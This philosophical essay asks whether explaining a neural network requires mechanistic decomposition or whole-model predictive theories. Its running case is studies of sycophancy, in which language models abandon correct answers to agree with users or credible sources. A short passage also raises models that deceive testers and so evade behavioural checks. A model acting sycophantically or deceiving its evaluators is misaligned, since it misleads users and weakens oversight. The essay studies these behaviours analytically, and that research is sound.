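# Whether explaining a neural network requires taking it apart or can rest on predictive theories of the whole model

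## What does it mean to explain a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, and training sets the strength of each connection. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on very large networks of this kind. The companies that build them know how they trained them, but often cannot say why a given network gave a given answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out why, and people disagree about what would count as an explanation. Some hold that explaining a network's behaviour requires tracing it to parts inside the network and to the way those parts work together. Others hold that a well-tested theory of the whole network can explain its behaviour without examining those parts. Philosophers of mind, including Michael Tye and Lawrence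 Shapiro, had a version of this dispute in the 1990s over what a scientific account of the human mind has to look like.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its experiments with a multiple-choice question whose right answer is helium. The model picks helium when asked the question plainly, but picks hydrogen when the user adds that they believe the answer is hydrogen. The question is why the model changes its answer.

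One explanation of why a model agrees with a user is that it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users more than the facts warrant, and that sycophantic models give way under conditions we can state. Another is that certain components inside the network detect the user's stated view and push the output towards it. Both explanations could be true, but people disagree about whether the first explains anything on its own.

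### Inside a language model

A network's weights are the strengths of its connections, and a large model has billions of them. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes training as an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the training data. The size of that gap is called the loss. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, change with every prompt.

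A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a score to every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this step produces a chatbot's reply. Chen and colleagues end each multiple-choice prompt with an unfinished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be a letter. Whether the model is right or sycophantic then depends on which of two letters scores higher.

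The computation passes through the layers in order (Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in that study, has 32). Each token in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. The model predicts the next token from the final state of the last token's stream, so anything the user said earlier must reach that stream to affect the prediction. This makes attention heads a natural place to look for the source of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares the 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose activations best reveal sycophancy with the 32 that reveal it least. The most revealing heads concentrate on the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees, while the others spread their attention more evenly.

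### The two answers at work

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, study how models behave without looking inside them. They asked eight current models 200 questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After each model answered, a scripted user pushed a particular answer for three more turns. Where a question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where it takes many clues to refute the user. On personal choices, which have no checkable answer, the models endorsed the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations. The way the user pushed made little difference, though plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

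On the hard puzzles, models gave in to the user 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could not. Much of what looks like flattery is a model with no answer of its own following a user who sounds certain. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is not a single property of a model. Saying that a model gave in "because it is sycophantic" predicts little unless the explanation also states the conditions, such as whether the model could solve the puzzle itself.

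Chen and colleagues go the other way. They took three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights and kept only the questions that a model got right when asked plainly and wrong once the user had voiced an opinion. Then they ran the network both ways, copied activations from the opinion-free run into the other at one chosen spot, and checked whether the right answer came back. The technique is called patching. Call Δ the score of the right letter minus the score of the user's letter. The effect of a patch is

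(Δ after the patch − Δ with the opinion) ÷ (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it undoes the opinion's effect completely.

They also needed a control, because a patch might just interfere with how the model chooses a letter. So they ran prompts that contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped, which is a good reason for the model's letter to change. In Llama, patching those prompts had no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on, so the model selects its answer there. When the prompt included an opinion, patching began to help at around layer 12. Information about the user's view had therefore reached the last token well before the model selected an answer.

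Disabling a few early attention heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely changed accuracy on plain questions, though in the other two models the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user only described the wrong answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it, but only four were the same when the user merely asked "Are you sure?" That question involved a different group of heads, which seems to suppress the original answer. So the "opinion heads" explain the hydrogen case but not sycophancy in general.

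Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, complicate both answers. They attached false claims to factual questions and varied who made the claim. A claim from an apparently credible source swayed models far more often than the user's own belief did, although the user's belief swayed them more than a neutral third party's. Telling the model that the user would never see its answer made little difference. "Sycophantic" may therefore be the wrong word for much of this behaviour, or at least too narrow. The researchers then chose 1,000 weights in each of two small open models, purely for their role in sycophancy, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, so it would have been wrong to label these "the sycophancy weights".

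### Parts, predicates and theories

A decomposition of a system lists its parts, what each does, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues offer a partial decomposition. A model-level predicate is a term that applies to the whole model and not to a part of it, such as "is sycophantic" or "has loss 1.9". A model-level theory is a set of testable generalisations stated in such predicates. The finding that models concede more often when refuting the user takes more clues belongs to a theory of this kind. The claim "this model is sycophantic" hardly belongs to one, because it doesn't specify any conditions.

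Räz sorts kinds of interpretability by distinguishing what is being explained from what does the explaining. A black-box explanation of the output "hydrogen" draws only on how the model responds to other inputs, while another explanation of the same output may draw on the model's structure. Someone who isn't curious about that structure may still need an explanation that refers to it, just as a driver who only wants to know why the car stopped may have to hear about the fuel pump.

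### Three accounts of explanation

Whether either answer about the hydrogen case succeeds depends on what an explanation is. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues urge researchers to settle that first in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*. They discuss networks as models of the brain and treat prediction and explanation as distinct projects, but their advice applies equally to explaining the network itself. Philosophers of science have offered several accounts of explanation, and three matter most here.

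Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury dips before it climbs. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. The dip and the climb both follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the make-up of the thermometer. The derivation must be logically valid and need at least one law, and its premises must be testable and true. Prediction has the same form, except that the outcome is not yet known. Rates of yielding are not exceptionless laws, but Hempel later added a statistical version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in which a statistical law explains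 a single event if it makes that event highly probable. By that test, the 77.0% rate explains reasonably well why a model endorsed someone's personal choice. The 29.7% rate cannot explain why a model gave in on a hard puzzle, because it would lead one to expect the model to hold firm. The best-known objection to this approach is that the height of a flagpole can be derived from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

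In James Woodward's account, an explanation answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?". It identifies a variable that causes the outcome and describes how the outcome would have differed had that variable taken another value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents the account, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability. An intervention is a deliberate change that can affect the outcome only through the variable it targets; a randomised experiment is the standard case. The relationship can explain within a limited range, as Hooke's law does for a spring that hasn't been stretched too far. Both taking a network apart and predicting its behaviour as a whole can meet this standard, because the variable doesn't have to be inside the network. Yang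 and colleagues built pairs of questions on the same puzzle with the same clues, changing only the question and therefore how much work it took to refute the user. All eight models conceded more often on the harder question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues instead intervened on activations inside the network.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) starts from neurobiology and molecular biology, where universal laws are scarce. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, one nerve cell releases a chemical, which drifts across a gap and binds to receptors, changing the next cell's voltage. Explaining the signal means describing every one of these steps, and the explanation is incomplete if any is missing. The hydrogen case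 fits this pattern fairly well. The entities are heads. Early heads write the user's view into the last token's stream, and later heads retrieve an answer under its influence. A mechanist would still ask exactly how that influence works. On this view, a table of concession rates describes behavior that a mechanism is needed to explain.

### Three claims that come apart

People arguing about interpretability often conflate three claims that each need their own argument: that networks have real parts, that an explanation of a network must refer to those parts, and that safety work needs explanations that do.

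Engineers build neural networks from parts such as layers and attention heads, but a decomposition needs parts with particular functions, and it is less certain that networks have these. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond to any clear role, so researchers look for more abstract units. One tool they use is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The number of items it finds and how fine-grained they are depend on the experimenter's settings, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network, but a network could still have parts. A body has both organs and cells, and which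 of them a biologist discusses depends on the question.

Even if a network's parts are real, it doesn't follow that every explanation has to mention them. Machamer and colleagues, who defend mechanistic explanation, decline to claim that all explanations describe mechanisms. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery while, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, revealing nothing about how it acts. On Woodward's account, that finding already explains something. A person could accept every result about opinion heads and still say that models concede more on hard puzzles because the user's claim takes more work to check. The two sides may also partly be answering different questions. Explaining why Llama said "hydrogen" seems to require describing Llama's heads, but explaining why eight models from eight developers all concede more on harder puzzles may not require describing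 any one model's heads.

Conversely, someone might hold both that an explanation must cite parts with definite roles and that neural networks have no such parts. That person would have to conclude that neural networks cannot be explained.

Even if explaining a neural network requires taking it apart, safety work might manage without an explanation, as a sailor can use a tide table without a theory of gravity. A critic who thinks Yang and colleagues' figures explain nothing can still follow their advice to ask a question without attaching an answer, and to turn on the model's reasoning for hard problems. In the two models they tested, maximum reasoning cut concessions on the hard puzzles from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

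A single behavioural test can mislead. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the user's suggestion was correct on half the questions, and Claude Opus 5 took it up 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, so choosing the less sycophantic model here would mean choosing the more stubborn one. The researchers found this by running a second behavioural test, without examining the weights, so the example supports better measurement but does not yet support taking the model apart.

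Deception is a harder case, because a model that deceives its testers might pass any behavioural test they think of. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception from a model's internals as an open problem in the field. Someone could well decide that safety work on deception requires examining the internals, and still think that a theory of the whole model explains why it gives in to users on hard puzzles.

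## What did Tye and Shapiro require of a scientific account of the mind?

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and wants. Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to free the slaves, and that seems a good explanation even though nobody knows what his neurons were doing. In the 1980s and 1990s, some philosophers asked what justifies including such explanations in science. Some wanted beliefs and wants to be shown to be built from things already accepted in physics or biology. Others thought a successful psychology would be justification enough.

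Beliefs and wants are difficult to fit into a scientific account because they are about things. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which here doesn't mean doing something on purpose. Stones and electrons aren't about anything, and physicists don't need the notion to describe them. A brain contains the same kinds of particles as a stone, so it is hard to see how a state of someone's brain could be about Julius Caesar, who has been dead for two thousand years.

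The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried that there might be no account of what role beliefs and desires play in the physical world, and that if there was none, perhaps nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, call this conclusion intentional irrealism and quote Fodor's warnings about it. He said that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", and elsewhere that if nobody could say what role the intentional plays in the physical world, "we should stop spending the taxpayer's money" on a science of it. Fred Dretske worried that beliefs might exist but cause nothing, in which case he saw little point in listing them among the contents of the mind. Another worry was that if there were no laws about beliefs, there might be no serious science of them.

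### Building the mind from approved pieces

To settle the worry, Fodor asked in 1984 for a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words like "means", "believes" or "about". Several philosophers tried to supply one. Dretske started from information in the engineer's sense, in which a tree's rings carry information about its age. Ruth Millikan held that what a brain mechanism represents depends on what natural selection shaped it to do. Bontly (2001), in *Should Intentionality be Naturalized?*, calls the project reductionist in spirit, because all these accounts explain aboutness in terms that apply just as well to things with no mental life, such as tree rings.

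Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Nature of Nature* (1997), named the project Lego naturalism. Hochstein, in *When Naturalisms Collide*, quotes his description of it: the Lego naturalist wants to build the mind from pieces "that our nonintentional sciences have already certified as natural". The name is unkind but fair, and it shows that the project requires much more than a theory of the mind that doesn't contradict science. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, observes that philosophers began by demanding that theories of the mind be consistent with science, and then usually took "consistent with" to mean "reducible to". Reducibility is a much stronger requirement. Meteorology, for example, is consistent with particle physics, but nobody has derived weather forecasts from particle physics.

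By 1987 Fodor no longer insisted on "if and only if" and would accept a sufficient condition for one thing's being about another, as long as it avoided the forbidden vocabulary. Stich and Laurence reply that such a condition is far too easy to supply. For example, if R is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Meaning Holism is a crazy doctrine", then R is about meaning holism. That condition is sufficient but uninformative. Fodor could rule out such conditions by requiring that they follow from the meaning of "about", but then he would be asking for something nearly as hard to find as a definition. Hochstein reports that, decades later, critics of mental representation still say nobody has given a satisfactory account of how the physical world produces content.

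### Tye, and whether a failed reduction would matter

Michael Tye's *Naturalism and the Mental* appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1992. Stich and Laurence, who finished their own paper early that year, say in a note that they were then delighted to discover that Tye had "independently arrived at a very similar view". They hold that nothing dreadful follows if the intentional can't be naturalized, so Tye was probably not a reductionist. It is less clear how far he agreed with them. Stich and Laurence also attack several demands weaker than reduction, and Tye may have shared their conclusion about reduction while still wanting some link between the mental and the physical.

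Tye and Shapiro start by asking what "naturalizing" would have to mean for Fodor's fear to make sense. Something terrible would have to follow if the intentional couldn't be naturalized in that sense, and there would have to be some reason to think it couldn't be. They go through the candidate meanings one at a time, and each fails at least one of these conditions.

If naturalizing a term means defining it, then "represents" probably can't be naturalized, but neither can much else. Fodor himself had argued more forcefully than anyone that few terms can be defined. Philosophers have tried for centuries to define "knowledge" and "cause" without success, and have done no better with "paint" or "pig", but nobody concludes that these things don't exist.

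Naturalizing may mean finding a hidden essence, as chemists found that water is H₂O. Stich and Laurence point out that couches, wars and famines exist without an essence of that kind. Things without one can also be causes. Shooting and dying are no more likely than couches to have a hidden essence, yet Booth's shooting Lincoln caused Lincoln to die. Scientific laws don't seem to require essences either, since "inflation" and "fitness" appear in such laws and nobody has found the essence of either.

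The most promising reading uses a relation called supervenience. Mental properties supervene on physical ones if two things can't be physically alike and mentally different. More exactly, a class of properties S weakly supervenes on a class B when, for every possible world w and any things x and y in w,

if x and y share all their B-properties, then x and y share all their S-properties.

Strong supervenience also compares things in different worlds. It entails weak supervenience, so it fails whenever weak supervenience fails. If the failure of weak supervenience is harmless, the resulting failure of strong supervenience is harmless too. Supervenience means only that fixing the physical facts fixes the mental ones, and it doesn't require defining the mental in physical terms.

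Whether beliefs supervene on B then depends on what B includes. If B includes only a creature's present internal physical state, they do not. The stock example is a particle-for-particle duplicate of George Bush in a distant part of the universe. Bush has beliefs about Gorbachev, but his twin has never had any contact with Gorbachev and has beliefs about Twin-Gorbachev instead. Their beliefs therefore differ even though their internal physical states are the same.

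Stich and Laurence accept all this but question why it should be a problem. A perfect copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso, because Picasso didn't make it, and a perfect forgery of a $100 bill is not a $100 bill. A molecule on Mars that matched HIV atom for atom would not be HIV unless it shared an ancestry with the virus on Earth. Picassos, banknotes and HIV all exist, even though what makes them so is not just their internal makeup. Such properties can also figure in causes and laws. If a Picasso sculpture falls on a man and kills him, then a Picasso killed him, whatever a perfect copy would have done. And it may well be a law that HIV infection destroys most of a person's T-cells.

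Adding more physical properties to B changes little if "physical" means the sort of property that appears in the laws of physics, since having met Gorbachev isn't such a property. Adding every non-mental property, including location and history, makes the supervenience that Fodor wanted hold automatically, because two things in the same world with exactly the same location and history are one thing and can hardly differ in their beliefs.

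That last step is a little too neat, because it relies on comparing things within a single world. Supervenience seems able to fail when we compare whole worlds. Stich and Laurence imagine a world just like this one in every non-mental respect, except that Dan Quayle has no thoughts and is "just a mindless organic robot". They reply, correctly, that the logical possibility of such a world doesn't show that anyone in this world lacks thoughts. But many physicalists want to say that such a world is impossible in some sense stronger than logic, and would be disturbed to learn that it wasn't. Stich and Laurence regard that debate as a swamp and stay out of it, remarking that nobody has given them a reason to think supervenience fails in the stronger sense. This is enough to answer Fodor, but it leaves open whether a naturalist should insist on some link to the physical anyway.

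### A looser link, and what it rules out

One such link is constitution, meaning that mental things consist of physical things, whether or not anyone can translate statements about the mental into statements about the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* states physicalism about the mental roughly this way, saying that mental entities consist of items "that can also be found in stones, rivers" and other ordinary things. A related idea is realisation, where a physical state fills the role that a higher-level description specifies, as a strip of printed paper can fill the role of money.

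Fodor accepted a picture of this kind for the sciences in general. As Loewer describes it in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, particles, fields and quantum states constitute or realise everything there is, and the laws of microphysics are complete in their own domain. But special sciences such as biology and economics have their own kinds and laws, which do not reduce to physics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is the sort of law Fodor had in mind. Coins, banknotes and wampum all consist of particles, but no description in the language of physics would pick out all of them.

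Loewer thinks that the three claims are in tension. If the particles fix everything and their laws are complete, it is unclear what role remains for the laws of economics. He compares this to what Jaegwon Kim calls the exclusion problem. But the combination is at least a coherent goal, and it shows that a philosopher can require a tie to the physical without requiring a reduction.

Even a tie this loose excludes souls, ghosts and any vital force unknown to physics. People once took these seriously, so the requirement has some content. Mathematical objects are a harder case, since the set of prime numbers doesn't consist of particles and physicists could hardly do without sets and numbers. Among ordinary material things, though, the requirement excludes almost nothing. People born in early January, for example, consist entirely of particles, and there is nothing supernatural about having a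 date of birth. If constitution is all it takes to be natural, then being a Capricorn is as natural as being a mammal, and astrology can't be faulted for classifying people by something unphysical.

A stricter requirement would be that the property itself, and not just the thing that has it, play a part in causal laws. This would probably exclude being a Capricorn, which has little effect on people. But the laws would then determine which properties qualify. To find out which properties figure in laws, one has to look at what the sciences have established, and this is where Shapiro starts.

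### Shapiro lets science decide

Shapiro proposes defining the natural by how science studies things rather than by what they are made of. Hochstein quotes him as saying that "we should allow the natural to be defined by the methods of science". On this view, whether intentionality is natural depends only on whether cognitive science, which studies thinking and perception and uses the notion constantly, is a successful science. If it is, psychologists may talk about beliefs without first showing how a brain state comes to be about, say, Caesar, though such an explanation would still be interesting.

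Gravity is the best example in support of this attitude. Collins, quoted by Hochstein, recalls that Newton in effect presented gravitation as a force that acts at a distance. European critics called it occult. Newton found it troubling too, but he went ahead because the theory worked. Rejecting gravity would have been a mistake, but a Lego naturalist of the time would have had good reason to do so, because nobody could explain it in terms of components that science already accepted.

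Philosophers now usually call the two positions ontological and methodological naturalism. Ontological naturalists hold that something is natural only if it stands in the right relation to physical or otherwise accepted entities. Methodological naturalists hold that something is natural if successful science needs it, whatever it consists of. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "methodological naturalism" for a different view, about whether philosophers can manage with scientific methods alone.) In a 2022 work on mental representation, Samuel Taylor treats these as the only two options for anyone who wants to naturalise content. Hochstein objects that the labels are misleading, since both camps are interested in what exists. The difference is that only ontological naturalists set a condition beyond scientific success, such as being physical or having causes and effects.

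Shapiro also claimed that a thing can be natural by either test and fail the other. Being a Capricorn passes the ingredients test but fails Shapiro's, because no successful science has any use for it. Sets pass Shapiro's test and fail the ingredients test. Penelope Maddy argues that set theory and the sciences that rely on it give good reason to accept sets as real, although they have no location and cause nothing. Taylor likewise concludes that if some entities could serve methodological naturalism but not ontological naturalism, the two are different projects and philosophers shouldn't treat them as one. Hochstein argues that in practice neither project can proceed without borrowing from the other.

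Bontly wrote that reductionism is the source of an ongoing debate among people sympathetic to naturalism. Fodor thinks a naturalistic view of the world requires a successful reduction. Stich and Laurence think nothing important would be lost if reduction failed, and Shapiro thinks reduction is the wrong test of whether the mental is legitimate.

### Useful fictions

Successful scientific theories often invoke things that don't exist, which is a problem for Shapiro's standard. Hochstein gives the example of the ideal gas law, which predicts how real gases behave by treating them as ideal, though no real gas is. Evolutionary biologists also build models with infinite populations. If whatever a successful theory invokes is natural, and whatever is natural is real, then ideal gases and infinite populations should be real too.

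A methodological naturalist has a decent answer to these examples. Chemists and physicists discovered that there are no ideal gases without help from metaphysicians. They know that real molecules take up space and attract one another, they can say when the ideal gas law will go wrong, and they have better equations for those cases. So the standard for accepting that a thing exists should be that it survives when scientists correct the theory's known simplifications, not just that the theory mentions it. Hochstein's own statement of the view includes something like this standard, since it admits only what plays a necessary role in the best current theories.

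That answer doesn't help when scientists haven't settled which parts of a theory are simplifications, as with mental content. Alex Rosenberg holds that creatures like us can't do without attributing beliefs, even though the attributions are false. Adrian Downey says something similar about one popular theory of the brain, whose explanations could need representations even if representations don't exist. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, holds that the physical states that do the representing are real but takes a pragmatic view of what they represent. In earlier work she called talk of content a gloss on the theory that connects its mathematics to the questions people wanted answered, such as how anyone sees depth in a flat image. *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* describes a position of this general kind, on which citing content helps explain what people can do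 even though the content isn't real.

It is hard to see how Shapiro could use his standard to show these people that they are wrong. They agree with him about which theories succeed and how much those theories rely on representation. They disagree about whether that success is a reason to believe that representations exist, so pointing to it again won't persuade them. He could reply, with some justification, that they are applying a standard to beliefs that nobody applies to electrons. He could also follow Maddy, who distinguishes thin realism, on which the science itself fully explains what its objects are, from robust realism, which requires a further account of why the science is reliable. Thin realism would count beliefs as real, but it might count them as abstract objects, like sets, and it isn't obvious that a belief that exists only in that way could have made Lincoln sign anything.

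Both standards admit more than one might like. The constitution standard admits Capricorns, and the success standard admits things that even the people who use them may regard as fictions. Requiring reduction would be much stricter, but Stich and Laurence show that it would also exclude pigs.

### "This model is sycophantic"

Tye and Shapiro were writing about minds, and neither paper discusses interpreting neural networks, but their dispute can be applied to neural networks too. Suppose someone says that a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users more than the facts warrant. What would it take for that description to be naturalistically respectable?

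A Lego naturalist would want a statement of the form "a model is sycophantic if and only if C", where C describes weights and activations. Since the heads behind the hydrogen answer varied with the model and the kind of pressure the user applied, C would have to be a long list with separate entries for each model and kind of pressure, and the list would grow as new models appeared.

A subtler obstacle is that the experimenters' measure of agreement depends on meaning. They compared the scores of two letters, but someone had to read the question to know which letter was right and which one the user had endorsed. "Agrees" and "the facts warrant" are also terms about content, so a strict Lego naturalist would want to rebuild them from approved pieces too.

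The model's sycophancy easily meets the constitution requirement, because the model is a computation running on chips and nobody thinks its sycophancy involves anything non-physical. But almost any other predicate that is true of the model would also meet the requirement, including one that gives its release date.

Sycophancy as defined here does not supervene on a model's weights. Suppose two identical copies of a model are used in different towns. In each town, an early message in the conversation says the local museum is closed on Sundays, but users then keep saying it is open, and the model goes along with them. The museum does open on Sundays in the first town but not in the second. The copies have the same weights, receive the same words and give the same replies, but only the second is agreeing with something false. If sycophancy depends on the facts, then it depends partly on what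 lies outside the model.

Whether a model is sycophantic can depend on facts outside it, but that is no reason to deny that there are sycophantic models, just as Stich and Laurence replied that perfect copies are no reason to deny that there are Picassos. They suggest defining narrower stand-ins for beliefs, and someone who wants a property that belongs to the model alone can do the same for sycophancy. One such property is a tendency to move towards whatever answer the user asserts. Shapira and colleagues came close to measuring this when they counted how often each model adopted the user's suggestion, right or wrong. An engineer looking for a cause inside the network would do better to look for the narrower property, because patching activations can't reveal outside facts such as whether a museum is open.

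On Shapiro's standard, the question is whether a successful science of model behaviour needs the word "sycophantic". The word may fail this test, even though it might seem the more lenient one. Yang and colleagues deny that sycophancy is a single property, and the models that Shapira and colleagues tested deferred to credible sources even more than to users. If findings like these hold up, the generalisations that survive may be about how models weigh what they read against what they can work out, and the theory may not need the word "sycophantic". The word would still be true of some models, just as "weed" is true of some plants even though botanists have no use for the category.

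The same standard can be applied to more psychological descriptions. Suppose someone says that a model flatters users because it wants their approval. An ontological naturalist will ask what in the network a want could consist of. A methodological naturalist can begin by asking whether the description helps predict what the model does. A model that wanted approval ought to flatter less when it is told that the user will never see its answer, but Shapira and colleagues found that telling it so made little difference. That result counts against the description, at least for those models, and reaching it didn't require an account of what a want is. The opposite result would have raised the question of whether the want was real or only a useful fiction.

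### Natural and explanatory are different questions

None of this settles whether calling a model sycophantic explains anything. A model's release on a Tuesday is a natural fact about it, but explains nothing about hydrogen. Conversely, physicists explain the pressure in a tyre by treating the air as an ideal gas, although ideal gases don't exist.

This limits how much support each side in the interpretability dispute can draw from the philosophers. A model does consist only of weights and activations, as people who want to take networks apart sometimes point out. But that is a claim about what the model is made of, and it doesn't make a theory of the whole model a worse explanation. Similarly, the fact that coins consist of atoms doesn't make Gresham's law a worse explanation of why silver coins vanish from circulation.

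People who prefer theories of the whole model can't simply borrow Shapiro's standard either. It makes what counts as natural depend on successful science, which, as Hochstein states the standard, means science with the best explanatory theories. Applying it therefore requires already knowing what makes an explanation good. Woodward's followers and strict mechanists disagree about whether Yang and colleagues' concession rates explain anything, so they will also disagree about whether the predicates in that theory meet Shapiro's standard. In 1997 Shapiro was arguing about what deserves to be called natural, and he turned to psychological explanation itself in later papers. A mechanist could accept his whole 1997 argument and still require an explanation of a neural network to describe its parts.

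## Why might an explanation have to name parts?

Mechanists hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the organised parts that produce it. They have two main arguments. One is based on neuroscience models that predict behaviour accurately but seem to leave it unexplained. The other is a thought experiment about a machine that converses sensibly because someone stored every sensible conversation in its memory. Philosophers made both arguments before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and some have since applied them to neural networks.

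### Predicting without explaining

If someone wags both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up, the fingers will suddenly start moving as mirror images of each other. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this in 1985 with a single equation. Let φ be the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 when they mirror each other and π when they move in parallel. Then

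dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Mirrored movement is always stable. Parallel movement is stable only while b/a stays above 1/4, and below that the slightest wobble tips the fingers into mirroring. The equation predicts the sudden switch, and it also predicts that slowing down again won't undo it.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, deny that this is an explanation. The variable φ describes how the fingers move relative to each other, and a and b don't stand for any nerve, muscle or region of the brain. On their view, a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind it, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables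 correspond to causal relations between those components. A model that fails this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon, however accurately. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, draws the same line between computational models that explain and those that only describe or predict.

Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. A model can predict a phenomenon without explaining it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.
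2. What an explanation adds is information about what produces the phenomenon.
3. Organised parts produce the phenomena that neuroscientists study.
4. So a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its terms correspond to those parts.

Hardly anyone disputes that a barometer reading doesn't explain a storm, but parts aren't the only things that produce phenomena. An experimenter can bring on the switch by telling people to move their fingers faster, but can't bring on a storm by pushing a barometer's needle. On Woodward's account, an explanation says how the outcome would differ if a cause were different, so the finger equation explains something and the barometer reading doesn't. Kaplan and Craver therefore need the stronger premise that an explanation must also describe what lies between the cause and the effect. Whether Yang and colleagues' concession rates explain anything depends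 on the same premise. When the experimenters made it harder to refute the user, the models gave in more often, but nothing in the resulting table corresponds to a component of a model.

### The machine that looks everything up

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that passes by looking up its replies. In Grzankowski's (2024) retelling, in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, there are finitely many sensible ways to open a conversation and finitely many sensible replies at each turn until it ends, and somebody programs all of them into a computer. If each speaker had just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of twenty messages could go in 10⁶⁰ different ways, more than the number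 of atoms in the Earth. The machine is still logically possible, and Block thought it obvious that it wouldn't be intelligent, even though it talks just like someone who is. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A mechanist doesn't have to settle the question, because the example supports a simpler argument about explanation. Suppose a person and a lookup table would give the same reply to every possible message. Then any generalisation about which replies follow which messages is true of both of them or of neither. But "it finds its reply by looking up the conversation so far" is true only of the table. So no collection of such generalisations, however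 complete, can describe how either of them works.

This argument seems sound, but it shows only that a theory of behaviour leaves something out. Mechanists sometimes want the stronger conclusion that such a theory explains nothing. That doesn't follow, because if both the person and the table reply curtly after an insult, the insult explains the curt reply in both cases.

But what the theory leaves out can matter a great deal to anyone who wants to change the system. Erasing one entry from the table spoils only one conversation, while a person who forgets what "tomorrow" means will make mistakes in countless conversations, including many that nobody has ever had.

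### Grzankowski on testing GPT-4

In 2023 a team at Microsoft published a study of OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model tasks in mathematics, coding, law, medicine and psychology, many of them unusual enough that it couldn't just repeat a memorised answer, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski calls their method black-box interpretability because it examines only the model's inputs and outputs. He thinks it is the wrong way to find out whether a model is intelligent.

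Part of his complaint is about borrowing tests from psychology. When a child passes a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs, psychologists have independent reasons to think her brain works much like an adult's, since the two share an evolutionary history and a similar anatomy. To a lesser degree, the same is true of a crow that bends a straw to get food out of a bottle. GPT-4 learned from internet text and runs on silicon, so we can't assume it has the similarity that makes these tests informative about children.

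Grzankowski also worries about mimicry, as in the case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for seven times two, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators put blinders on him, changed the questioner, and used questioners who didn't know the answer, and they found that Hans was reading cues from the people around him. Grzankowski admits that they discovered this by observing more behaviour. This is a substantial concession, because it means that well-chosen tests from outside can sometimes reveal how a system does something.

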